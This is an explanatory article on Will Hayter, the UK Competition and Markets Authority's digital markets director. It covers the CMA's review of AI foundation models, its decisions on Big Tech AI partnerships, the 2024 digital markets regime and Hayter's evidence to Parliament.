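# Will Hayter and the UK competition authority's approach to AI foundation models

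## Hayter's post and the powers of the CMA

Will Hayter is Executive Director for Digital Markets at the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK body that enforces competition and consumer law and reviews mergers. He leads its work on the largest technology firms, which since 2023 has included AI markets. The UK government chose to rely on existing regulators instead of creating a new one for AI, as the committee chair Greg Clark noted in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), where Hayter was a witness. Each regulator therefore deals with AI within its own field, which for the CMA means market power and the treatment of consumers, including who can afford to build AI systems, on what terms other businesses can use them, and whether dissatisfied customers can leave. Other regulators and ministers handle safety, privacy and copyright.

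### Career

Before taking the post, Hayter worked at Ofcom, the communications regulator, and at the UK Regulators Network, and held several jobs at the CMA. By June 2019 he was the CMA's Senior Director for Policy and International, according to the Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee's *Oral evidence* (2019). The CMA's official biography, *Will Hayter*, also lists a central government role as Director of the Transition Hub, at the Cabinet Office and 10 Downing Street.

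In April 2021 the CMA set up a Digital Markets Unit to prepare for new powers over large technology firms. Parliament had not yet passed the law granting them, so the unit existed only in "shadow" form. Hayter became its Senior Director that year. On 29 January 2024 the CMA announced that he would be promoted to Executive Director on 1 February, join the board and report directly to the chief executive, Sarah Cardell.

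In his September 2026 speech *On track*, Hayter (2026) described himself as "the person responsible for leading implementation" of the new powers. But a committee of the CMA's board takes the formal decisions in these investigations, as Cardell explained to peers in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025). A finding against a firm is therefore the CMA's, and Hayter's statements about it in speeches or to Parliament are his own account of the CMA's position.

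Years earlier, on 7 November 2017, Hayter, then a project director, appeared before the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, whose *Collated Oral Evidence Volume* includes the session. He had just led a CMA study of digital comparison tools, the websites and apps people use to compare prices for things like insurance and energy. More than 90% of the users the CMA asked thought the sites served them well. Their main worry was what the sites did with their data.

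Hayter based his evidence on that study. In his hopeful scenario, a service would read a customer's bank and card statements, watch the market, suggest cheaper suppliers and point out duplicate subscriptions. In his gloomy one, the same technology would make markets harder to understand and people would stop shopping around. His single recommendation to the committee concerned data portability, a customer's right to move personal data from one firm to another. He reasoned that a newcomer could not offer the hopeful scenario's service without it.

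Lord Hollick pressed Hayter on the technology giants, which could outbid anyone for talent and young companies. Hayter answered that a large company "is not necessarily a problem" and that trouble starts when it abuses its position. Hollick asked whether Google's share of search, which he put at 80%, would stifle AI in the UK. Hayter said it would not in itself, but that the CMA was keeping a close watch. He also warned against rushing to create new rules and regulators, because this could hold back innovation. This was a fairly orthodox position for a competition official in 2017, and it assumed that the CMA could catch an abuse in time with its existing tools. The law Hayter now implements is based on a different assumption, that some companies' positions are strong enough to justify rules before any abuse has occurred.

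### Foundation models and their supply chain

The peers did not ask about foundation models in 2017 because none existed yet. A foundation model is a large machine learning model, trained on vast amounts of data, that developers can adapt to many tasks. The large language models behind chatbots are one kind. The CMA's *AI Foundation Models* (2023) dates the first public one to 2018, when OpenAI released GPT, and counts around 160 by September 2023.

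Building such a model takes computing power above all. Training often runs on hundreds of specialised chips called AI accelerators, and NVIDIA was the main supplier in 2023. A developer without its own machines usually rents them from a cloud company or partners with one. Developers also need data, both for the initial training and for fine-tuning, an optional later stage that fits the model to a particular job such as customer service. They also need research scientists and engineers, who are scarce, and enough capital to pay for all of this.

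A developer can bring a finished model to the public in several ways. It may build its own product on the model, sell access through an API (an interface that lets another company's software send requests to the model), or release the model itself for others to run and modify, with or without conditions. Meta let most businesses use its Llama 2 model free of charge, but required an extra licence for any service with more than 700 million monthly users. The public uses these models through products such as chatbots, search engines, coding assistants and office software.

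A separate company could run each of these stages, or one company could run them all. The CMA found in 2023 that Microsoft, Amazon and Google owned data centres and other infrastructure and also sold products that they could build the models into. A rival developer may then depend on such a company for both computing power and access to customers. The company could restrict the supply of computing power or raise its price. It could also make its own assistant the default on a phone or in an office suite, which is a form of self-preferencing (favouring one's own products on a platform one controls). A company with a social media platform can also improve its model using data on how people respond to what they see there, and a newcomer has no comparable source of data.

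The CMA reasoned that if only a handful of firms could make the leading models, they would be able to keep those models closed and impose unfair prices and terms, and would have less reason to innovate. Customers might also be locked into one firm's products. These risks do not make it unlawful for a firm to own several stages of the chain. In its *AI Foundation Models Technical update report* (2024), the CMA accepted that the largest firms bring money and expertise and have themselves driven innovation. Its narrower concern is that a rival with a better model might fail because it could not get chips or reach users. The CMA developed this concern in its 2023 review and its later work on partnerships.

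### The older tools

Before 2025 the CMA had four main ways to act, and Hayter's evidence of 2017 happens to supply an example of nearly every one.

**Merger control** lets the CMA investigate mergers and block or attach conditions to those that would substantially reduce competition. In 2017 Hayter told the peers that the European authorities had so far made most decisions on mergers of large datasets. Since the UK left the EU, the CMA has taken on larger and more complex cases.

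The CMA carries out **enforcement after the event** under the Competition Act 1998, which prohibits price-fixing agreements between competitors and the abuse of a dominant position. Hayter cited a £90 million fine on drug companies for excessive pricing, and a case in which two poster sellers on Amazon's marketplace agreed on prices by email and used an algorithm to carry out the agreement.

**Market investigations** let the CMA examine a whole market and order changes even if no firm has broken the law. One led to Open Banking, under which customers can tell their bank to share their transaction data with other firms.

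**Consumer law** prohibits misleading and unfair treatment. The CMA had just opened a case on whether hotel booking sites made clear how they ranked their results. At the time, it could not fine a company for such a breach without going to court. Clifford Chance's *The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* (2024) explains that the 2024 statute that created the digital markets powers also lets the CMA impose these fines itself, up to 10% of worldwide turnover.

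The CMA can use merger control only when there is a merger, and it can use either kind of enforcement only when it can prove a breach. A market investigation requires neither a merger nor a breach, but it is a long inquiry into one market at one time, and technology firms can change their products before the CMA finishes it.

### The digital markets regime

A Treasury-appointed panel of experts, led by the American economist Jason Furman, proposed the standing powers. Its 2019 report, *Unlocking digital competition*, recommended a digital markets unit and a code of conduct for the most powerful platforms. In 2020 the government asked the CMA to lead a Digital Markets Taskforce, with Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office, to work out the design. The taskforce's advice that December contained most of what Parliament later enacted. One member of the Furman panel told MPs in June 2023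 that the panel had expected the next big thing to involve AI and machine learning, according to Parallel Parliament's *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill (Second sitting) Debate* (2023).

The *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* (the 2024 Act) received Royal Assent on 24 May 2024, and its digital markets powers came into force on 1 January 2025. They apply only to a firm that the CMA has designated as having strategic market status (SMS), and only in the digital activity the designation covers, so a company can have SMS in search but not in cloud computing. A digital activity means providing a service over the internet, providing digital content, or doing anything else for the purposes of either, which includes chatbots as well as search engines.

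To designate a firm, the CMA must be satisfied on four points:

- The activity has a link to the UK, such as a significant number of UK users.
- The firm has substantial and entrenched market power in the activity. The CMA has to look at least five years ahead and allow for developments that it could foresee if it left the firm alone.
- The firm holds a position of strategic significance. Any one of four facts will do: it is very large in the activity; many other businesses rely on it; it could extend its power into other activities; or it can heavily influence how other firms behave.
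- The turnover of the firm's whole group exceeds £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK.

The five-year forecast is probably the hardest part of the test to apply to AI, because models go out of date quickly. By September 2023, Google had already replaced the model behind its Bard chatbot with a stronger one. A firm that leads with one generation of models can fairly argue that nobody knows who will lead with the next. It is easier to apply the test to an older business, such as search or office software, and then ask whether the firm could extend its power into AI, which is one of the four facts that establish strategic significance. The turnover condition also makes the test easier to apply to established firms, because a young developer doesn't meet it until its revenue is high enough, however popular its product is.

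An investigation begins when the CMA has reasonable grounds to think that it may be able to designate. It must publish a notice that sets out those grounds and the scope of the investigation, and it must consult the public on its proposed decision. It has nine months to decide, which it can extend in certain circumstances. If the CMA misses the deadline, the law treats it as having decided against designation. A designation lasts five years, and a new investigation must start at least nine months before it expires.

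Designated firms must report certain mergers and file compliance reports, as Lewis Silkin's *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* (2024) sets out. The main constraints are conduct requirements, which the CMA writes for one designated firm in one designated activity. Under the 2024 Act, each requirement must be proportionate, be one of the types the Act permits, and serve at least one of three aims: fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency. The CMA can, for example, require a firm to trade on fair and reasonable terms or to present default settings in a way that lets users make an informed choice. It can also forbid self-preferencing, the unfair use of data, and restrictions on interoperability (the ability of other companies' products to work with the firm's own).

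One item on the list lets the CMA stop a firm from running its other businesses in a way that materially strengthens its power in the designated activity. For a firm with SMS in search, that could plausibly cover how it runs an AI assistant.

The CMA must consult the public on every conduct requirement before imposing it, but it may hold the consultation while the designation inquiry is under way. Cardell told the Communications and Digital Committee in January 2025 that the CMA intended to run the two in parallel so that a first set of rules could follow soon after a designation.

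Pro-competition interventions go further than conduct requirements because they let the CMA order changes to the market itself. The CMA must first carry out a separate investigation into whether some feature of the activity is harming competition. An intervention could oblige a firm to open its data to rivals, for example, whereas a conduct requirement might oblige it to treat their requests for data fairly. In principle, the CMA could also order a firm to separate parts of its business.

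When the CMA suspects a breach of a conduct requirement, it has six months to investigate. The firm has a defence if its conduct benefits users enough to outweigh the harm to competition and the benefit would not exist without that conduct. If the CMA finds a breach, it can order the firm to stop and to repair the damage. In urgent cases, it can issue an interim order before it reaches a finding. The final offer mechanism is a last resort for disputes over payment. Each side submits the terms it regards as fair, and the CMA must pick one of the two offers. Both sides have a reason to be moderate because the CMA is likely to reject an extreme offer.

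The maximum fine for a company is 10% of its group's worldwide turnover, or £2.5 billion for a group at the £25 billion threshold.

With such large sums at stake, the right of appeal became one of the most disputed parts of the Bill. Stowell (2023), writing to the business secretary as chair of the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, reported both sides. Apple complained of "sweeping authority" with too little opportunity to challenge it. Amazon wanted appeals on the full merits, in which a tribunal can replace the regulator's judgement with its own, as a stronger check against mistakes under a new regime. News publishers and the consumer group Which? preferred judicial review, which is limited to whether the regulator acted lawfully and is usually quicker. Parliament kept judicial review for most decisions and allowed merits appeals against fines.

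The CMA can also accept commitments, which are promises by a firm, instead of imposing a conduct requirement. The 2024 Act provides for commitments at a later stage, when a firm is already under investigation for a breach, but in practice the CMA has used them earlier and more freely. Hayter regards commitments, formal designations and less formal agreements as parts of a single toolkit.

### The contrast with the EU

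The European Union pursues much the same aims by a different method. Its Digital Markets Act sets out a list of duties in the law itself for every company that the European Commission designates as a "gatekeeper", although some duties concern only particular services. These duties overlap heavily with what the CMA can demand. Better Regulation's *The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* (2024), a guide for businesses, describes the British obligations as unique to each firm but similar to those on gatekeepers.

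Cardell, without naming the EU, told the Lords committee in January 2025 that "one-size-fits-all" rules sometimes risk chilling investment and innovation, and that bespoke rules would let the CMA target particular harms. The regime was then a week old, so she was stating an intention and had no results to cite. The British design is slower to bind firms than the EU's. An EU gatekeeper's duties are already set out in the statute, and it must comply within six months of designation, whereas a firm with SMS need not obey a conduct requirement until the CMA has drafted it, consulted on it and shown that it is proportionate.

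## The review of foundation models and AI partnerships, 2023 to 2025

On 4 May 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out, the CMA opened an "initial review" of foundation models. The CMA wanted to examine how the markets for these models might develop, what that would mean for competition and consumers, and which principles should guide those markets. It was not investigating any firm. In a white paper that March, the government had asked regulators to consider how AI fitted their existing duties, and the review was part of the CMA's response. The review did not cover artificial general intelligence, most questions of AI alignment (whether AI systems act as people intend), jobs, copyright or data protection.

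The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published its report on foundation models on 18 September 2023, after hearing from more than 70 developers, businesses, consumer groups and academics. In a letter to the Lords Communications and Digital Committee that October, Hayter (2023) said the team had 15 to 20 people, equivalent to about ten working full time for four months.

It is unclear whether Hayter led the review or wrote its conclusions. He explained the review to Parliament and, as Senior Director of the Digital Markets Unit, replied when the committee wrote to Cardell about the CMA's AI work, but he did not say who led it. Cardell and Marcus Bokkerink, then the CMA's chair, signed the foreword to the launch document.

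### The outcomes the CMA described

The CMA looked at how foundation models are built, how they are used in other products and how consumers are treated. For each, it described good and bad outcomes and the unknowns that would determine which occurred, but it did not forecast how the markets would develop.

The good outcome for model development was a market in which many developers could get computing power, data and expertise on fair terms, and early leaders kept facing new challengers. The bad outcome would follow from several developments that were still uncertain. Developers had trained their models mostly on public data from the web. If private data became necessary, firms that already owned a lot of it would have an advantage that newcomers might be unable to match. If customers insisted on the best available performance, or if models had to keep growing, only the richest developers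 could keep up. The CMA cited a consultancy's estimate from March 2023 that a new cutting-edge model cost $50 million to $90 million or more. If a few models became good at nearly everything, customers would have little need for the rest.

Open models could offset some of this, because they let a business start from another developer's work. The CMA was unsure whether they would last. One prominent contributor planned to stop developing models after releasing several small ones. The CMA had also heard concerns that a company might release open models to attract developers, then close the models once those developers depended on it.

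The markets that use models were working fairly well in 2023. A business could train its own model, adapt another company's, pay for access through an API or write a plug-in for a chatbot, and could switch between these options or combine them. The CMA feared that this choice would shrink. A company that made a leading model and also sold products built on it might supply competitors with a worse version of the model. Customers might get their assistant, documents and search from one company and find it too much trouble to leave. To avoid this, the CMA wanted systems to work with one another and customers to be able to take their data with them.

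The CMA was uncertain how foundation models would affect competition in markets such as search. It thought ChatGPT might disrupt Google's position, but also that the leading search engines might add models to their products and become stronger. Much depended on feedback effects, in which a product with more users collects more data, improves faster and so attracts still more users. Two stakeholders told the CMA that these effects were immaterial because concerns about quality and safety kept developers from feeding users' reactions straight into a model. The CMA expected stronger effects in search, where an answer that helps one person will probably help the next, than in products where each customer has different needs. It decided it was too early to draw a conclusion.

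The CMA's main worry for consumers was that they would act on false information. It cited an estimate, from one test, that ChatGPT fabricated unverifiable information in response to about 11.4% of user queries. In an experiment with 1,500 participants, people who had used an AI writing assistant that favoured particular opinions agreed with those opinions considerably more often in a later survey. The CMA also warned that models might make scam emails more convincing and fake reviews cheaper to write, though it was unsure whether anyone would use them for such reviews. In the bad outcome it described, people would trust chatbots too much, fail to notice sponsored results in their answers, and have no effective way to complain, since the developer and the business using the model could each blame the other.

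The Consumer Rights Act 2015 already covered part of this. It makes a business that sells digital content to a consumer responsible for the content's quality, regardless of who made the underlying model, and the business cannot use its contract terms to avoid that responsibility.

### The principles

The CMA drew seven principles from these outcomes. The table below follows the list in its *Proposed principles to guide competitive AI markets and protect consumers* and adds an example of the conduct each principle should prevent.

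| Principle | What the CMA proposed | Conduct it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Ready access to key inputs, without unnecessary restrictions | A cloud company withholds computing power from a rival developer |
| Diversity | A lasting variety of business models, both open and closed | A developer closes its open models once others depend on them |
| Choice | Enough options for businesses to decide how to use models | A supplier offers its model in only one form, on its own terms |
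| Flexibility | Freedom to switch models or use several | A supplier traps customers with restrictive contracts or incompatible systems |
| Fair dealing | No anti-competitive self-preferencing, tying or bundling | A software company forces customers to take its AI assistant with another product |
| Transparency | Information about the risks and limits of what models produce | A business hides the fact that its answers come from a model |
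| Accountability | Developers and the businesses using their models answer for what consumers receive | A business disowns what its chatbot told a customer |

The principles are not binding by themselves. The CMA cannot fine a firm for harming "diversity", and when it confirmed the principles in 2024 it could only urge firms to follow them. They mainly indicated how the CMA meant to use powers it had or expected to get, and the CMA added that it was "ready to intervene where necessary".

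The principles also differ in how much they add to existing law. Fair dealing adds little, because it covers only "anti-competitive" self-preferencing, tying and bundling, without defining "anti-competitive". Access and diversity go further, because a firm without a dominant position can generally refuse to supply a rival, and competition law does not oblige a developer to release open models.

The CMA then consulted on the list, meeting more than 30 organisations and holding a workshop with 45 people from universities and civil society. Most supported the principles, though some asked what they would mean in practice at each stage of the supply chain. *Competition in AI Foundation Models and the CMA AI Principles* (2025), from Meta's Open Loop policy programme, later welcomed the CMA's collaborative approach. It also reported that UK organisations were unsure how the regulations on foundation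 models fitted together, and that this held back their use of the technology. Firms lose little by endorsing voluntary principles, so their support is weak evidence that they would change their conduct.

In April 2024 the CMA confirmed six principles. JD Supra's *The UK’s CMA and AI Foundation Models* explains that the CMA had merged flexibility into choice, which now covered switching between models and using several. The other changes were mostly additions:

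- Under fair dealing, firms should not use partnerships, or their ownership of several stages of the supply chain, to insulate themselves from competition.
- Under transparency, businesses should make it clear when a service uses a foundation model.
- Under accountability, developers should give businesses enough accurate information to assess a model, so that those businesses can inform their own customers.

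Some of those consulted also wanted to hold people who misuse models accountable. The CMA accepted that such users might be accountable, but said developers and businesses should design their systems with misuse in mind.

### From "curious" to "real concerns"

The CMA published an update paper on 11 April 2024, and Cardell, its chief executive, presented the findings to competition lawyers in Washington the same day. In *Opening remarks at the American Bar Association (ABA) Chair's Showcase*, she said that when the CMA began this work "we were curious" and that now "we have real concerns".

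The CMA was concerned about a few companies that already had market power elsewhere and were now active at almost every stage of the AI supply chain, naming Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Apple. It argued that some of them had the ability and the incentive to shape AI markets in their own interests, because they controlled things that rivals needed and AI threatened businesses in which they were already strong.

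The CMA described three linked risks. One was that firms would restrict access to computing power, data or expertise to hold back competing models or protect a related business such as search. Expertise had become very expensive. According to press reports, OpenAI had offered Google researchers pay of up to $10 million a year. Cardell accepted that businesses may hire whom they like, but thought competition would suffer if challengers could no longer recruit or keep the few people able to build these models.

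Another risk was that large firms would use their hold on customers to steer them towards particular models. Microsoft had already put its Copilot assistant into Office, Windows and Bing. The CMA acknowledged that such integration can benefit users, but a customer whose software comes with an assistant may never try a better one.

The remaining risk was that partnerships would reinforce the power of the same firms. This risk is connected to the other two. For example, a developer needs computing power, so it makes a deal with a cloud company. The cloud company may get a stake in the developer or the right to distribute its models, and can then build those models into its own products. Each step may make commercial sense for both sides, but the developer could still end up depending on a company it might otherwise have challenged.

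The CMA counted over 90 partnerships and strategic investments involving these five companies and the chip supplier Nvidia, which shows how closely connected the industry was but not whether the deals were harmful. The CMA said that such deals could be essential to independent developers and that it had to judge each one on its facts. It would be more concerned if a partner already had power over a key input or a market where the model might be used, if the model was highly capable, or if one partner gained influence over the other's development or sale of models.

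The CMA said it would examine the supply of AI chips, continue its investigation of the cloud market and review more partnerships. It also promised another update for autumn 2024. The CMA's page for the review lists no publication after 16 April 2024. The CMA says there that it now does this monitoring as part of its wider work.

### The case for waiting

The CMA's own evidence gives good reason to think it was moving too early. Developers released more than 120 foundation models between September 2023 and March 2024, bringing the known total to over 330. Of the new ones, 52 were open and 21 were closed or limited. Google and Anthropic had released models that they said matched or beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on several tests, and more companies were announcing AI chips. A regulator that intervenes in such a market may misjudge where it is heading, and may scare off the investors new developers depend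 on. Microsoft objected along similar lines when the CMA began to look at its deals, saying that hiring people and taking small stakes in start-ups were common business practices that promoted competition.

Cardell answered that competition authorities almost certainly should have responded faster to the large digital platforms over the previous 10 to 15 years. Technology markets can "tip", meaning that customers and data gather around one or two firms until a better product can no longer break in. By the time an authority has proof of this, it may be too late to restore competition. Cardell accepted that the outcome for AI was uncertain and that some concentration of key inputs might be inevitable.

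This is a good reason to watch the market closely, but a weaker reason to restrict what firms do in it. The CMA acknowledged that some markets for AI products might not have the features that make markets tip. Its actions by April 2024 were also modest, since firms were free to ignore the principles. The objection is stronger against merger reviews, which can delay a deal or leave it in doubt for months.

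### Partnerships and merger control

One reason Cardell gave for using merger control more often was that some partnerships were so complex and opaque that the CMA might not understand them without its merger powers. She also suspected that firms had structured some deals to stay outside the merger rules, and hoped that more reviews would clarify which deals the rules covered.

In December 2023, the CMA had invited comments on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. Two weeks after the Washington speech, it did the same for Microsoft's partnership with the French developer Mistral, Amazon's investment in Anthropic, and Microsoft's hiring of staff from Inflection, a chatbot developer. In July 2024, it also invited comments on Anthropic's partnership with Google's parent company, Alphabet.

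The CMA can investigate a deal only if it creates a "relevant merger situation" under the Enterprise Act 2002. Two businesses must come under common ownership or control, and the deal must be large enough. At the time of most of these cases, a deal was large enough if the target had UK turnover of more than £70 million, or if the two businesses together supplied at least 25% of some category of goods or services in the UK and the deal increased their share.

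This law has three levels of control. The highest is a controlling interest, normally a majority of the votes. Below it is de facto control, where one company decides the other's policy in practice without holding a majority. The lowest is "material influence", the ability to significantly affect the other company's commercial policy. A stake of more than 25% will usually give material influence, and the CMA may look at stakes of 15% or more. It also considers board seats and commercial ties, so a developer's dependence on one supplier of computing power can count. The law treats a move to a higher level as a new merger.

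In May 2024, the CMA decided that Microsoft's partnership with Mistral did not give Microsoft material influence over the company, so it did not qualify for a merger investigation. Microsoft had invested €15 million, which would convert into a stake of less than 1%, and had agreed to supply computing power and distribute Mistral's models. Mistral also offered its models through Google's and Amazon's cloud services.

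The CMA reached the same conclusion about **Alphabet and Anthropic** in November 2024. Alphabet had invested far more, but its shares carried no votes and it had no seat on Anthropic's board. The CMA also did not find that Alphabet's cloud and distribution agreements with Anthropic gave it material influence.

In September 2024 the CMA found that it could not review Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic, because Anthropic's UK turnover was not above £70 million and the two companies did not meet the 25% market share test. The decision therefore did not depend on whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. Even an investment of this size in a leading developer could be too small to review, because the tests were based on the target's UK turnover and the companies' UK market shares, not the price.

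Microsoft's deal with Inflection qualified for merger review, although Microsoft had not bought the company. In March 2024 it had hired Inflection's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and most of the team, and had licensed the company's technology. The CMA treated the team and its know-how as a business that had passed to Microsoft. On that reasoning, a company cannot avoid merger control simply by hiring a start-up's staff instead of buying its shares. The CMA still cleared the deal in September 2024, because Inflection's chatbot had a very small share of UK use and had failed to build a lasting audience, so its loss as a competitor made little difference.

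The review of **Microsoft and OpenAI** took longest, from December 2023 to March 2025. The CMA considered that Microsoft had acquired material influence over OpenAI when it first invested in 2019. It was too late to investigate that change, because the CMA generally has four months after a merger is completed and made public. It therefore had to decide whether Microsoft had since gained de facto control. This question became pressing in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days, with Microsoft closely involved. The CMA found that Microsoft had a high level of influence but did not control OpenAI's commercial policy. It took into account January 2025 changes to the partnership that made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft for computing power.

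The CMA therefore blocked none of the five deals, and it decided whether competition would suffer only in Inflection's case. In the other four, it found that the merger rules did not apply. Joel Bamford, the CMA's Executive Director for Mergers, warned that the OpenAI decision did not clear the partnership of competition concerns. Bamford and other merger officials led these cases and spoke about them publicly, while Hayter's responsibilities were in digital markets.

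From 1 January 2025, the 2024 Act raised the turnover threshold to £100 million but also added a test aimed at large buyers. Under this test, the CMA can review a deal if one party has at least a 33% share of supply and more than £350 million of turnover in the UK, and the other has some UK connection, even if the two do not compete. A deal like Amazon's might now meet this test, but the CMA would still have to show that the investor had gained material influence.

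## Hayter's evidence to Parliament, 2023 to 2025

Between October 2023 and January 2025 Hayter answered Parliament's questions about AI once in writing and twice in person. MPs and peers were still debating the Bill that became the 2024 Act on the first two occasions, and the Act's digital markets powers had been in force for six days by the third. His position barely changed. He thought the CMA should deal with market power and the mistreatment of consumers whatever technology was involved, and that it needed no law about AI to do so. But he told both Houses that the CMA lacked one power it would need.

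### The letter of October 2023

In September 2023 the Lords Communications and Digital Committee wrote to the CMA, one of ten regulators it questioned for an inquiry into large language models. Hayter sent the CMA's answers on 9 October. He wrote that the CMA had no staff who specialised in AI governance. It assembled lawyers, economists, policy officials and technologists for each project, then moved them to other work when the project ended. It had nine data scientists, with money for five more, as well as three data engineers and 20 technologists. Two weeks later Dame Melanie Dawes, the chief executive of Ofcom, told MPs that about 50 of her 1,350 staff worked on data science and machine learning. At the same hearing Hayter said the CMA's budget would have to grow tenfold to match technology companies' salaries.

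The peers also asked about audits. The CMA had not audited any large language model in the previous five years. It had completed around ten audit-like investigations of other large systems, a minority of them purely for its own understanding.

A gap in the law mattered more than the headcount. The CMA could demand documents and information from a firm, but it could not make the firm test its own algorithms. Hayter's example was that it could not require a business to enter particular prompts into its AI system and hand over the results. CMA staff can try out a public chatbot themselves, but that does not help much with a system that a firm has built for internal use or that treats each customer differently. To find out whether a shopping assistant quotes higher prices to some people, an investigator would want to send it the same request many times, changing one detail about the customer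 each time. Hayter wrote that the CMA needed to examine AI at work in this way to detect breaches, gather evidence, design remedies and check that they were working.

The Bill would supply such a power, but only for the digital markets regime. Competition and consumer cases under other legislation have their own information-gathering powers, and the Bill did not add testing to those. The CMA could therefore test the systems of a firm with SMS when enforcing the new regime, but could not use the same power to find out whether a smaller company's chatbot had misled customers or whether competitors had used an algorithm to fix prices. At the time of the letter, the CMA was investigating whether Amazon and Google did enough to stop fake reviews, including whether fraudsters could get round their detection systems. A test could help to answer that question, but the new power would not have covered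 it because this was a consumer case.

Even under the new regime, Hayter expected the CMA mostly to review a designated firm's own plans for checking its language models, rather than audit the models itself. He also warned that it could be difficult to get enough detail from firms about their AI systems, such as about their training data.

Parliament did not close the gap, because the 2024 Act places these investigatory powers in Part 1, which deals only with digital markets. In January 2026 the UK government's consultation paper *Refining our competition regime* acknowledged that in ordinary cases the CMA might have to send several rounds of questions about an algorithm, and that written answers sometimes failed to reveal what the algorithm did. The paper proposed extending the digital markets powers to competition and consumer cases, so that the CMA could order a business to produce simulated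 outputs, carry out a specified test, or temporarily change what its users see.

The CMA supported the proposal and asked the government not to confine it to algorithms, since the existing powers have no such limit. Which?'s *DBT's consultation on refining our competition regime* also strongly supported it. There is a reasonable case for caution, because an order to change what customers see is intrusive, and under the proposal any business could receive one, not just a few very large firms.

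The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 announced a Competition Reform Bill. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright noted that the official summary did not mention the algorithm powers, but advised against concluding that ministers had dropped them. At the end of October 2026, three years after Hayter's letter, the CMA still did not have the power. The UK government was still analysing the responses, and the Starmer administration, which had made the proposal, was no longer in office.

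Hayter had expected to give oral evidence to the Lords inquiry, but Hayley Fletcher, a CMA director, appeared in his place at short notice on 21 November 2023. She told the Communications and Digital Committee that she had led the CMA's work on foundation models. The Bishop of Leeds asked how, "beyond wishful thinking", the CMA would stop the largest firms from concentrating power. Fletcher pointed to the CMA's proposed principles, which were not binding.

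Baroness Stowell, the chair, then told Fletcher that Hayter's letter described quite limited powers to interrogate AI, whereas her answers made it sound as if the CMA was "on top of it all". Fletcher replied that she had meant that competition and consumer law apply at every stage of the supply chain. She accepted there were some limitations, but thought the CMA had so far had the tools it needed. Both accounts can be true, since a law may apply to a firm even if the regulator struggles to prove what the firm's system did. Hayter warned peers of that difficulty much more clearly in his letter than Fletcher did in her answers.

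### The Commons committee, October 2023

Hayter appeared with Dawes before the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 25 October 2023. Dawn Butler asked him how far the CMA had got in regulating AI, if the advance of AI stood at ten. "We are certainly not aiming to regulate AI," he replied, and he declined to give a number. He said the CMA was looking for particular problems, such as AI contributing to a firm's market power or misleading consumers, and had reviewed foundation models early to avoid having to work out later what had happened. When Butler asked whether the CMA was keeping up or catching up, Hayter did not choose between the two, but said it had spent time on this technology because it looked general-purpose enough to affect all kinds of markets.

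Aaron Bell asked whether the UK had got its regulation wrong in the first wave, with Google search and social media. Hayter said it probably had, because the traditional tools "have not proved very effective" in some fast-moving markets, where power can build up very quickly. He had warned peers in 2017 against rushing to create new rules, but he now wanted to set requirements in advance for firms with acute market power, to prevent some of the harm.

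Bell asked how quickly the CMA could make a designation if everybody started using a new service within three weeks of its launch. Hayter conceded that a designation would take the full nine months in many cases, because the CMA has to collect evidence and consult. He added that the CMA would also want to lift a designation quickly if an unforeseen rival undermined the firm's power.

Chris Clarkson asked whether the UK was right to adapt its existing regulators' work instead of following the EU's more heavily regulated model. Speaking only about competition, Hayter said that badly made regulation can keep small firms out of a market if only the really big ones can cope with it. Clarkson asked whether some large firms favoured regulation for that reason, and Hayter said only that there had been speculation to that effect. His warning is sound for rules that impose the same costs on every firm,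 but it applies much less to rules for the largest firms alone, such as those of the digital markets regime.

He also distinguished the CMA's work from the safety of the most advanced, or "frontier", models. The government was about to host its AI Safety Summit, and the CMA was taking part only in the surrounding events because the main meeting was about frontier safety. But the debate about open-source models involves both competition and safety. When Greg Clark, the committee's chair, asked for the CMA's view of these models, Hayter repeated the 2023 review's view that they can help competition. He acknowledged concerns about safety and security, said the CMA would not champion open source "to the exclusion of all other considerations", and left the choice to the government.

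Clark's main complaint was about the Bill. The government's white paper had promised an analysis of gaps in regulators' powers, and Clark asked whether the CMA had done one while Parliament could still amend the Bill. Hayter replied, "Yes, in effect." He had already mentioned the missing testing power to Butler, but only after she pressed him to say what he would add, and he had called it an example of "specific points of detail". Clark asked several times whether there were others. Hayter did not think so, though he hesitated "to profess perfect foresight".

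Clark said he was not hearing a very active appraisal, even though the CMA had just published its principles, a suitable Bill was before Parliament, and an election was approaching. He detected "a kind of sluggishness". Hayter apologised if it seemed that way and said he was not trying to be evasive. He said the CMA had few complaints because it had spent years working on the proposals with the government, first through the Digital Markets Taskforce and later with the officials preparing the Bill.

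That is a believable reason for being broadly satisfied, although a body that helped to design a law may not be the best judge of what it lacks. Clark had a point about the testing power. Sixteen days earlier Hayter had written to the Lords that it was "critical" for the CMA to be able to interrogate AI in its working context, and that the gap "could hamper" enforcement. He used much milder language with MPs, who could have tabled an amendment. He named the problem to both Houses, and the decision belonged to ministers and Parliament, so the outcome was hardly his fault. But a stronger answer might have helped to close the gap, which was still there when Parliament passed the Act seven months later.

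### The Lords committee, January 2025

Hayter appeared with Cardell before the Communications and Digital Committee on 7 January 2025. By then the CMA had its new powers and was about to open its first investigations. Cardell answered most of the questions on strategy and economic growth, and Hayter answered most of those on how the regime would run.

When Baroness Harding asked Will Hayter about his biggest operational concerns, he raised regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of the firms it oversees. The CMA's participative approach makes this a real risk, because staff will spend months in discussion with each designated firm. Hayter said the approach "does not just mean cosiness" with those firms, and that the CMA had to hear from their competitors, customers and advertisers as well as consumer groups and wider civil society. To help small businesses take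 part, many of which have no lawyers or regulatory staff, the CMA had tried a short plain-English summary of its draft guidance, online round tables and a new portal for comments. It also planned to stagger its first investigations so that the deadlines would not all fall together.

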